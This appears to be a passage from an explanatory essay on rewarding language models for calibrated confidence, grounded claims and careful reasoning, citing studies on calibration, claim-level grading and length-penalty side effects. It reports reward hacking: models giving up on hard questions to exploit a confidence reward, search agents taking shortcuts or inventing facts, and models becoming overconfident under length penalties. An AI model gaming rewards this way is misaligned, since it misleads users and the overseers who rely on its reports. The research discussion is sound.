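Tan and colleagues call this "confidence reward hacking". On HotpotQA, doubling the Brier score cut accuracy by about 16% on easy questions and 54% on hard ones, as one would expect if the model was giving up on the questions it was least likely to get right. On BigMath the same reward barely reduced accuracy, so models don't always exploit the flaw. The balanced reward kept nearly all of the accuracy. On BigMath it also produced well-calibrated confidence, whereas training on correctness alone left the model overconfident.

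Even a sound reward can leave a model's confidence uninformative. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% confidence is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues found something similar in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), after training Qwen3-8B with the reward from Damani and colleagues. Between an easier math test and a harder one, the model's accuracy dropped by 39.1%, but its average stated confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

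They trace this to how the model behaved before training. Three models they examined gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model using only its own outputs, so it can hardly train a model to output "20%" if the model almost never does so.

To fix this, they first teach the model to use the whole confidence scale. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the share that were right and that answer's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 20 of the 50 were right, the target is 70% for a right answer and 20% for a wrong one. The model then practices on equal numbers of examples at each level of confidence. This improved calibration with all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, and made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy stayed about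 the same.

### What the scores leave out

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time and state 90% confidence. One opens a source before every answer and the other relies on memory. All the rewards described so far would treat them equally, because those rewards depend only on the answer, the stated confidence and the solution. The developer might not learn which model was checking sources until users asked about something that had changed since training.

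Still, these rewards do encourage checking when it improves accuracy. If opening a source raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to 90%, a model rewarded only for correctness gains 0.3 per question. With the Brier score added, it gains 0.45. With a penalty of 3 for errors, it gains 0.6, because without the source it should abstain and score 0. But the incentive exists only on questions whose answers the developer knows, and many questions people ask chatbots have no answer key.

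A right answer can also come from bad reasoning. A model might work out the number of electoral votes needed to win the US presidency by writing "there are 538 electors, and half of 538 is 270". Half of 538 is 269, and a candidate needs one more. The model gets the right answer only because its arithmetic error makes up for the step it forgot. Wang and colleagues' remedy also has this weakness, because it trains the model to imitate the reasoning behind every right answer, including the lucky ones.

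### Marking the work as well as the answer

A developer could have someone grade each step of the reasoning, which would catch the mistake about half of 538. But the written steps may not reflect how the model reached its answer, just as a rater's explanation may not reflect how the rater chose. Checking a source gives firmer evidence, because anyone can open it and see whether it supports the claim.

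Separate marks for accuracy, support and confidence would record much more than a preference label does. Suppose that both answers to the election question from the start cite the same page, which gives the total number of electors and the number needed to win:

| Claim | Accurate? | Supported by the cited page? | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "I think a candidate needs 270 of the 538" | Yes | Yes | Slightly too low |
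| B: there are 270 electors in total | No | No | Too high |
| B: how states award their votes | Yes | No, the page doesn't cover it | Higher than the source justifies |

The last row shows a careless assertion that happens to be true. Neither a preference label nor a right-or-wrong mark would reveal the carelessness. Separate marks also help when raters legitimately disagree. Two raters who prefer different answers may agree on every mark in the table and differ only on how heavily to weigh a wrong figure against a clear explanation. The developer can then set that weight openly instead of leaving it to each rater.

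*Chaining the Evidence* (2026) applies part of this idea to search agents, models that look up information over several steps. When only the final answer earned a reward, agents could get the full reward despite taking shortcuts or inventing facts. The paper keeps the reward for a correct final answer and adds rewards for thorough reasoning, grounding claims in cited sources, and connecting the pieces of evidence. It reports that this combination discouraged shortcuts and led to more complete, better-cited answers.

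*ClaimDiff-RL*, the method for training image captioners, gives a more detailed comparison between marking separate claims and giving one overall score. An AI judge lists the differences between the model's caption and a reference caption, checks each one against the image, and records the type and severity of any error. For comparison, the researchers trained other captioners on a single score from 0 to 10 from the same judge. The table shows results on a public captioning test, where 100 is perfect:

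| Reward | Counting objects | Average of nine skills |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 44.1 | 69.5 |
| Overall score, judge sees only the image | 31.1 | 65.8 |
| Overall score, judge also sees a reference caption | 37.0 | 67.9 |
| Claim by claim, the model's own errors only | 45.6 | 69.3 |
| Claim by claim, compared with the reference caption's errors | 49.8 | 71.5 |

The overall scores reduced false claims, but largely because the captions became shorter and left out more facts. A single number doesn't show whether a caption improved by getting things right or by saying less. Separate marks let the developer see the trade-off and adjust it. When all errors counted equally, captions averaged 2.18 false claims and 0.49 missing facts. Making severe errors count up to twice as much changed this to 1.32 false claims and 0.92 missing facts.

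These two experiments support marking the work, but neither compares it with ordinary human preference labels. One compares it with a right-or-wrong mark, and the other with an AI's overall score. It is also easier to check whether a picture contains three chairs than to check most claims in a long answer.

### When hedging becomes the safe choice

To keep models from hedging every claim, *ClaimDiff-RL* allows one hedge without penalty per 90 words of caption. The judge also treats "possibly red" as an error if the image clearly shows red, but it can accept the hedge if the image is unclear.

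The second rule is better than the first because it depends on the evidence. The count includes words such as "about", "roughly" and "appears", so a caption that says "about 40 people" moves closer to the limit even if nobody could count the crowd exactly. A developer who applied the same limit to medical or legal answers could penalize the answers in which doubt is most appropriate.

Rewards for stated confidence discourage blanket hedging. Under the reward from Damani and colleagues, a model that is right 90% of the time earns an average of 0.81 if it always states 90% confidence, but only 0.65 if it always states 50%. The penalty for wrong answers is less effective against excessive caution because it never applies to abstaining. If most of the training questions are too hard for the model, it may learn to abstain before it learns to answer, so the training set needs enough questions that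 the model can get right.

### When one correction feeds another bias

Many raters and reward models favor long answers, and an obvious response is to subtract points for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show how this can make careless assertion worse. They trained a small Llama model using a leading reward model, with no length penalty in some runs and increasing penalties in others:

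| | No length penalty | Largest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the decline. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused both changes. This comparison doesn't show that higher confidence caused the errors, since shorter answers also give the model less room to reason.

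Hedges probably link an answer's length to its confidence. They add words, so a length penalty discourages them, and the reward model probably already gave hedged answers lower scores. A developer who adds a length penalty because careless raters choose longer answers could therefore train the model to stop expressing doubt.

Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution, and they prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can't rule it out, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer. The trained language model will write new answers, in which different features may occur together than in the test set. Their proof uses four cases that differ only in the language model at the start of training. The same correction looks equally good on the test set in all four, but the outcomes range from a real improvement to a loss of quality.

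To find out whether correcting a reward for one bias has strengthened another, a developer has to use the corrected reward to train a language model, or at least to pick the best of many answers, and then measure what else has changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend doing this with at least two different starting models and tracking length, confidence and sycophancy. They reviewed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to rule out that one bias had replaced another. For twelve of them, researchers reported that the resulting answers had improved, but not whether other biases had grown. The same caution applies to removing a reward model's penalty on hedges, since training could then favor longer or more flattering answers instead.

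### Checking support takes effort too

Marks for support are reliable only if raters check the claims against their sources. If each of two answers makes six claims and a rater needs a minute to check each one, the comparison costs $4 at $20 an hour, eight times the price of a 50-cent label. If the company keeps the old price and time limit, raters will have to judge support by whether a citation looks plausible, which is how made-up web links won approval in Anthropic's early data.

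If most claims have proper support, simple agreement won't expose a rater who ticks "supported" every time, just as it didn't expose the rater who labeled every message "not toxic". The company could instead plant citations that don't support their claims. If it plants ten, a rater who ticks every box will miss them all, while a careful rater with an 85% chance of catching each one will catch at least six about 99% of the time.

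Having raters check one randomly chosen claim in each answer would reduce the cost. A comparison would then take two minutes and cost about 67 cents. If one claim in six is unsupported, raters will usually miss it, but a reward model can still learn from thousands of these checks which kinds of answer tend to lack support.

AI judges are cheaper still, but they also make mistakes. Three experts checked about 300 of the AI judge's labels in *ClaimDiff-RL* and found 87% correct. If errors are independent, a judge with that accuracy will label every claim in a ten-claim answer correctly only about a quarter of the time. A second AI judge agreed only moderately with the first about how many false claims each caption contained (a correlation of 0.54), and less about how many facts were missing (0.33), which is harder to judge because there is no sentence to check.

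A company could have AI judges check most claims and have raters check only a random sample and the claims on which the judges disagree. It could also ask raters to copy the source sentence that supports each claim. A supervisor can verify that sentence in seconds, but a rater could use a chatbot to find it.
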